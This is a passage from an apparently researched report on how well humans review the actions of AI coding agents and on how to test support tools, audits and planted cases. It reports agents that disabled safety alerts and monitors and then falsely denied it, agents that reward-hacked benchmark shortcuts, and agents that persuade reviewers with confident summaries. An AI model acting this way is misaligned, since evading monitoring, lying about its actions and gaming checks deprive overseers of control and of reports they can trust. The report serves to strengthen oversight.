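The disagreement calculation shows that anchoring would hurt the better reviewer and help the weaker one. Suppose the system's explanation leads reviewers to drop half their disagreements, whether they are right or wrong. The 97% reviewer then corrects about 243 errors instead of 485 and wrongly overturns about 143 decisions instead of 285, so final accuracy falls from 97% to 96%. With the 80% reviewer, accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%, because most of that reviewer's objections were mistaken. A company might therefore test explanations on inexperienced reviewers,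 find that accuracy improves, and then make its best reviewers less accurate by giving them the same explanations. In both cases, the share of overrides that are right stays the same, so monitoring that share would not reveal the change.

Anchoring can also build up over time. Carlucci and colleagues point out that agents read the company's existing code and documents before they write more. As agents write more of the tests and documentation, those increasingly reflect the agents' own judgements. If an agent tends to treat locks as faults, the documentation may eventually describe removing them as normal practice, and a reviewer who checked a new case against it would find no problem.

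An explanation can mislead without being false. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people mistake a fluent style or the presence of citations for accuracy. Some AI models agree with users more often than other people would, and users prefer and trust those models more. In a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, users rated conversations favourably even when their own beliefs, values or actions had become less in line with reality.

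These findings suggest that AI can persuade people in ways they welcome and do not notice. The evidence comes mainly from people using AI for their own purposes. Reviewers of flagged behaviour have been told to look for trouble, so they may be harder to persuade. But a reviewer who questions an agent lets it answer each doubt, which a written log can't do. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training agents, the agents could learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

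### Whether overseeing wears away skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI damages the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in *Ironies of automation* (1983) that as machines take over routine work, people get less practice but still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Developers who no longer write code may gradually lose the ability to recognise bad code, and those who learn the job with an agent may never acquire it.

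*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. When people later had to extend the work without the agent, they lost most of their advantage. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

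The evidence that people learn less about work they delegate is stronger than the evidence that they lose skills they already have. Someone who did not write a program will understand it less well, even if their general ability is unchanged. Brain connectivity during essay writing is also weak evidence of how well someone can judge an agent's log. Few of these findings come from people whose main job is review.

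There is some evidence against this. The hotline workers still recognised many wrong scores over 17 months of using the tool. But they had learned the job without it, and the study did not track whether individuals got worse. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, raters who had practised did better without help than raters who had not. Reviewing may therefore improve people's skill at reviewing while their skill at the underlying work declines. A reviewer of coding agents could become very quick at finding removed locks but slowly lose the ability to tell whether the code behind them was safe.

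Even a small decline could matter. If the reviewer's accuracy fell from 97% to 94% while the system's stayed at 95%, the system would be wrong in 45% of their disagreements instead of 63%. Always siding with the reviewer would then introduce slightly more errors than it corrected.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as a plan unfolds. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first point is persuasive for live review, but less so for a reviewer who reads a finished record at leisure. The second is a forecast that depends on whether tools for reviewers improve as quickly as agents do.

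They also argue that better tools and explanations help but will not solve the problem alone, because people need working memory, attention and expertise to use an explanation. Their remedies therefore include regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and ensuring that whoever approves an action does not benefit from its approval. For the reviewers of coding agents, regular unaided work could mean writing and debugging some code themselves. This takes time, and nobody has established how much practice would be enough.

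### Evidence from outside the agent

If an agent's explanation can anchor or persuade a reviewer, one remedy is to gather evidence without relying on the agent. The hotline study offers some support for this, since workers could consult records that the faulty calculation had not affected. But those records came from the same county systems that supplied the tool's inputs, so errors in them could have led the tool and the workers to make the same mistake.

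An incident in October 2026 shows why reviewers need such evidence. OpenAI agents stopped alerts from reaching people. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent then falsely denied what it had done to the programmer in charge. Ghaffary's *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026) explains that OpenAI is assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. Whatever the agent's reason, a reviewer who asked it what had happened would have received a false answer. An empty list of alerts would also have been misleading, so reviewers need some independent sign that the alert system is working.

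In a more encouraging case, a human maintainer refused an agent's harmful code during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. Maintainers decide which changes to accept into shared software. The refusal shows that a person with the authority to reject an agent's work can sometimes stop it, though a single case can't show how often that would happen.

A tool could pair each claim from the agent that controls access to the locked file with a source the agent can't alter.

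| Agent's claim | Independent source | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The colleague works on the project | Staff directory | Whether the directory is up to date |
| The file's owner agreed | The owner's original message, or a call to the owner | Whether the owner understood the request |
| The colleague's earlier edits caused no problems | The file's change history and incident records | Whether anyone noticed and reported the problems |

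Suppose a system is right in 9,500 of 10,000 decisions, and two review tools each make the reviewer right 96% of the time. With the first tool, which shows the system's explanation, the reviewer accepts all the sound decisions but disputes only 100 of the 500 errors. With the second, which shows independent evidence, the reviewer disputes 400 of the errors but also 300 sound decisions. If the reviewer always prevails, both tools leave 400 wrong decisions. All 400 are the system's own errors with the first tool, compared with only 100 with the second. If an uncorrected error is ten times as bad as a sound decision overturned, the first tool's mistakes do about three times as much harm as the second's.

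Real independent evidence might not have this effect. If another AI model gathers it, that model may share the agent's assumptions about what matters. People also need time to read the evidence, and those who approve actions without close review might ignore it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking agents' summaries against raw action logs. Software could do this for every case, so that people would read only the discrepancies. This would catch a false denial if the log was intact, but not a bad decision that the agent had summarised accurately.

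Hiding the agent's explanation altogether would also have a drawback, because the explanation may contain the only mention of something the reviewer doesn't know, such as the colleague's departure on Friday. The tool could show the independent evidence first, ask for a provisional verdict, and then reveal the explanation. The reviewer could change the verdict if the explanation pointed to a fact that other records confirmed.

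Independent evidence is least useful when the facts are already clear. A reviewer can use a staff directory to confirm that a colleague works on the project and a change history to check that her earlier edits were sound, but neither can settle whether someone in her position should have access. The file's owner or the company has to decide that, preferably before the agent starts granting access.

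## Testing whether the tool improves review

A company that builds a support tool has to test it on its own reviewers, because most of the experiments described so far involved other kinds of work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing suggestions also hold when people review autonomous actions. A programmer reviewing one suggested function has a few lines to check, while a reviewer of an agent may have to check edits to several files, a series of commands and a plan that changed along the way.

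### People, the tool, and both together

The test needs verdicts on the same cases from reviewers alone, the tool alone and reviewers using the tool, as in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. If the tool only displays evidence, the model behind it can still produce verdicts for the comparison, hidden from reviewers. The table shows invented results for a tool that is right in 95% of cases.

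| Who decides | Accuracy when the tool is right | Accuracy when the tool is wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tool alone | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Reviewer with tool | 92% | 50% | 89.9% |

The tool would have been more accurate without the reviewer. A company would miss this if it compared only the first and last rows, which show accuracy rising by ten percentage points with the tool. Reviewers corrected half of the tool's mistakes, but they also rejected 8% of its correct verdicts, and there were 19 times as many correct verdicts as mistakes. Reviewers might still be worth having if the mistakes they corrected were the most harmful ones.

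Reviewers shouldn't judge the same case twice, since they may remember it. The company can divide the cases into two sets, then have half the reviewers use the tool only on the first set and the other half only on the second. Every case then gets verdicts with and without the tool, so a difference between those verdicts can't be due to one set having easier cases.

The test also has to include cases where the tool is wrong. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment on people reporting illegal online content, in which some had no AI help and others had one of two kinds. The researchers randomly assigned different kinds of error to the AI's advice. Each person with AI help judged illegal content once with correct advice and once with wrong advice, so the researchers could measure how much the wrong advice changed that person's performance. A review team could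 run a similar test using errors its tool has really made, which may be harder to spot than invented ones. But if the tool erred far more often in the test than it usually does, reviewers would probably become warier than they are at work.

Harmful cases should be about as rare in the test as in the reviewers' normal queue, because people become less willing to report harm when they seldom see it. In the earlier example, 24% of the cases that reach reviewers are harmful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 80% to 90%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 200 verdicts on harmful cases with the tool and 200 without. A set of cases with 200 harmful ones would also include more than 600 harmless ones, and reading the whole set once would take about 69 hours at five minutes per case. A test in which half the cases were harmful would take about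 half as long, but it would measure how reviewers behave when harm is more common than in their normal queue.

### What to record

Overall accuracy can be misleading. A reviewer who dismissed every case in the example's queue would be right 76% of the time, so the company has to record hits and false alarms separately. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones without the tool, and the figures rise to 90% and 20% with it. The earlier formula gives a *d′* of 2.12 in both conditions. The tool has only made reviewers more willing to report harm, and an instruction to be stricter might have had the same effect.

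The time recorded for a case should run until someone finally closes it, because a summary that halves reading time saves little time overall if it leads reviewers to ask for more second opinions.

Reviewers should also say how confident they are before they learn the answer. If only 70% of the verdicts they call 90% certain are right, the company can't rely on their confidence to decide which cases need a second reader. Jain and colleagues asked raters for a judgement, their confidence in it and a rating of the assistant's helpfulness. Measuring these separately matters because people can like a display and feel more confident using it without catching more errors.

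What reviewers do before reaching a verdict can help explain the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained defects. In 23 instances, their further checks were generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its solution without saying what to examine. These checks would not necessarily expose the defect. For the locked file, opening the log would be a generic check, while checking whether the user knew about the lock when they said "go ahead" would be a relevant one.

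Companies can easily count how often reviewers override a system, but the count is a weak measure of how well they review. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and two reviewers each agree with it 95% of the time. If the first overrides exactly the 500 wrong decisions, no errors remain. If the second overrides 500 decisions at random, they correct about 25 errors and spoil about 475 sound decisions, leaving about 950 wrong.

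The amount of work that passes human approval is also a poor measure of whether the tool improves review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that such figures don't show how deeply people reviewed the work, how many defects they missed or whether approval changed any verdict.

### Planting cases with known answers

Planted cases help people notice rare harm, and they also give the test some cases whose correct answers the company already knows. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, a baggage-screening system that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they found them. The system also trains the screeners, so a company that uses the same planted cases for training and testing may see reviewers improve on those cases but not on real ones.

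A planted case that starts at the monitor tests the whole chain, but the monitor or the second stage may discard it before any reviewer sees it. To measure the reviewers' own hit rate, the company has to put planted cases directly into their queue. If reviewers catch 80 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate on such cases runs from about 71% to 87%, so even 100 cases give only a rough figure.

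A company can give an agent a chance to cheat instead of writing a fake breach. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the score on a public test but didn't help on hidden data. A large gap between the two scores was therefore strong evidence that an agent's result was not genuine. AI judges classified 57% of the runs as reward hacking. Logs like these may be more realistic than attacks written by staff, but a test would have to mix them with many honest runs to keep cheating rare.

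Knowing the correct result isn't always enough to judge whether an agent's work was acceptable. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, describe fieldwork in a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the readings for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and the agent would have passed if nobody had checked its method. A test of reviewers needs cases like this, and its answer key has to cover the agent's method.

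Researchers at the laboratory also argued about how much to tell the agents. One worried that detailed instructions would "smuggle a solution" into the task. The same can happen when a company briefs reviewers. If it tells them to look for removed locks, they will probably find more, but the test will no longer show whether they would have thought to look unprompted. The laboratory separated success on repeated attempts at one task from success when the wording varied. A company could likewise plant several versions of the same breach, varying the error messages and the agent's explanations.

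The main weakness of planted cases is that they resemble failures somebody has already thought of. Kezendirane's fixed rules, for example, caught every known kind of cheating but none of the new kind. A company can reduce the problem by having people who didn't build the tool write the cases, and by using some kinds of breach only for testing. It can also try the tool on each new incident before anyone adjusts the tool. Even then, the company won't know how often the tool would catch breaches that nobody has imagined.

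### Estimating what the monitor missed

Random audits can find unfamiliar kinds of harm, but they need very large samples when harm is rare. In the example, two of the 98,982 unflagged sessions are harmful, and a random sample of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including either. Suppose reviewers read such a sample and find no harm. If a share *q* of the sessions is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is about (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is roughly 3/*n*. With a sample of 1,000, reviewers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is at most about 0.3%, which would be about 297 harmful sessions.

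To lower the limit to 20 sessions, reviewers would have to read almost 15,000 sessions and find all of them clean, which would take about 1,240 hours. They could spread the reading over months, as long as the agents and the monitor stayed much the same.

These limits also assume that reviewers recognise every harmful session they read. If they recognise only 80%, the limit from the clean sample of 1,000 rises to about 371. Mistaking harmless sessions for harmful ones distorts the estimate even more. A reviewer who did this with 1% of harmless sessions would report about ten breaches in the sample, which would scale up to about 990 across all the unflagged sessions. A second expert should therefore check every breach that an audit finds.

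The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure. The company could read 500 of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions and 500 of the remaining 93,982. Each harmful session in the first sample would represent ten, and each in the second about 188. This would find more harmful sessions if those the monitor missed scored just below the threshold. But even if the second sample contained no harmful sessions, there could still be up to 564 among the low-scoring sessions, where an unfamiliar kind of breach might be.

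A second monitor gives another way to estimate the total number of harmful sessions. Suppose that over ten days the first monitor catches 180 harmful sessions and the second catches 160, including 144 that the first also caught. The first has caught 90% of what the second found, so its 180 are probably about 90% of a total of 200. However, this works only if the two monitors' misses are independent. If the first had caught all 160 sessions that the second caught, the company would estimate a total of 180 and conclude that nothing was missing, even if both monitors had missed the same 20.

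### When experts dispute the answer

All of these measurements need someone to decide which cases were harmful, and experts can disagree. Prasad and colleagues used two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. They agreed on 86.4% of runs in a task with no pattern to learn, where an honest agent could only guess. Much of that agreement could have come from chance, because both judges classified most of those runs as honest. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87 overall but only 0.52 on this task (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The judges differed on this task over how high a score luck could explain.

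Prasad and colleagues also collected 31 human labels, concentrating on difficult cases. After they removed the six unclear ones, each AI judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases (76%). The two judges agreed with each other in 23 cases, but in five of those the human disagreed with both. A company that treated agreement between two AI judges as proof would not have re-examined these five. The 76% figure does not show how accurate the judges are on ordinary cases, because the researchers chose hard ones. It would fall to 61% if the six unclear cases counted as mismatches.

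Some disputes arise because the question is ambiguous. The agents were told not to use the test answers except through the scoring program, but in the task with no pattern they often read the answers anyway to compare possible solutions. The AI judges were told not to count this as reward hacking if the final solution didn't depend on the leaked answers. A reviewer asked whether the agent broke a rule would therefore reach a different verdict than if asked whether its result was inflated. A test of the tool can record the two verdicts as separate labels.

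Two experts could label each case before the test, without seeing the tool's output or each other's verdicts. A third could settle disagreements where one expert had misread the standard. If experts still disagreed about a case, the company could report its results with and without it. Reviewers who marked such a case "tough call" and passed it to someone senior would arguably have given the best answer, so a scoring system that accepts only "breach" or "permitted" would penalise a tool for encouraging sensible caution. The company also shouldn't take its labels from the model that makes the recommendations, because the test would then compare the model's judgements with themselves.

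### Four conditions for effective oversight

A poor test result doesn't show what to fix. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight is effective only if the person can affect the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has control over their own actions and intends to reduce the risk. Their examples include a broken stop button and a job too dull to hold anyone's attention. The right-hand column gives a test for each condition.

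| Condition | What the reviewer needs | A possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the facts | Enough knowledge of the risk and how to reduce it | Ask reviewers who have only the tool whether the user knew of the lock, and check their answers against the full record |
| Power to act | An action that really changes the outcome | Have reviewers order a harmless practice agent to stop, without warning the technical staff, and time how long it takes |
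| Self-control | The ability to pay attention and carry out a decision | Plant similar breaches early and late in a shift, and see whether reviewers who spot them go on to act |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | Give matched groups the same case with and without an imminent release deadline |

Reviewers' access to the facts depends on how much time they have as well as on what the tool can display. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages came to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read, so a reviewer with five minutes could read only a small part of them.

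Employers can also discourage reviewers from using powers they formally have. The EDPS describes how Polish employment advisers could override an algorithm that decided how much support jobseekers received, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its credentials or demand that it repeat the work. The practice stop should therefore include whoever is on duty at night and any manager whose approval that person needs.

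Employers shape people's intentions too. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients, but performance targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued. In a test with plenty of time and no targets, the same staff might have reviewed notices well.

Questionnaires can't easily show whether a reviewer lacks information or lacks the power to act. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less responsible for causing its crash than people who had one. A reviewer who reports not understanding a case may therefore lack power rather than information, and practical tests can show which.

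Meeting all four conditions would still not show how much harm reviewers prevent, because the definitions don't set a minimum level of knowledge or power. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 expert seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues recommend also comparing how the AI system performs with and without oversight.

### What European rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Langer and colleagues include a summary by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of the two main provisions, Article 14 on oversight and Article 26 on the organisations that use the systems. The table compares these provisions with the EDPS guidance, which says it offers no legal interpretation.

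| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | EDPS guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Oversight takes place while the system is in use | Focuses on live oversight, with sampling and audits as further checks |
| Power | The person can intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output | The person can override without fearing consequences from the employer |
| People | The user organisation assigns people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Training includes examples of the system's failures, and people have enough time and suitable intentions |
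| Evidence of effectiveness | The law leaves open how effective oversight must be | Regular external audits examine whether people rely on the system uncritically |

A company could appoint a trained reviewer with a working stop button and still not know whether that person recognises harm. The EDPS audits come closer to testing this, and also consider whether people should record a judgement before seeing the system's advice. But the guidance sets no minimum hit rate, and Langer and colleagues note that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a value judgement.

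The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to explain how companies can comply. The rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not an AI company's internal coding agent.

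### The trials that researchers want

In its research agenda, AISI asks for trials with people to find cheap and effective ways of auditing suspicious AI activity, and to assess the benefits and risks of giving auditors specialised AI tools. It also asks researchers to measure the biases that arise when nearly everything an auditor sees is harmless, and to find suitable test tasks, such as spotting security flaws in unfamiliar code.

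Several studies partly answer AISI's questions. Shenoy and colleagues' audits used realistic sabotage, but it was far more frequent than reviewers would normally see, and the audits don't show how much the AI helped. Becker and colleagues tested planted cases, but only in a search for letters. *Looks Fine to Me* is closer to reviewers' work, although its participants were directing the agent themselves. A trial with rare breaches and realistic logs, in which reviewers worked both with and without the tool, would answer more of these questions at once.

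AISI also wants ways to remove sensitive information from logs before auditors read them. Researchers could test these methods by comparing reviewers' verdicts on edited and complete versions of the same cases. For example, if the editing software removed the user's messages about the locked file because they contained a customer's name, reviewers could see that the agent broke the lock but not whether anyone had given it permission.
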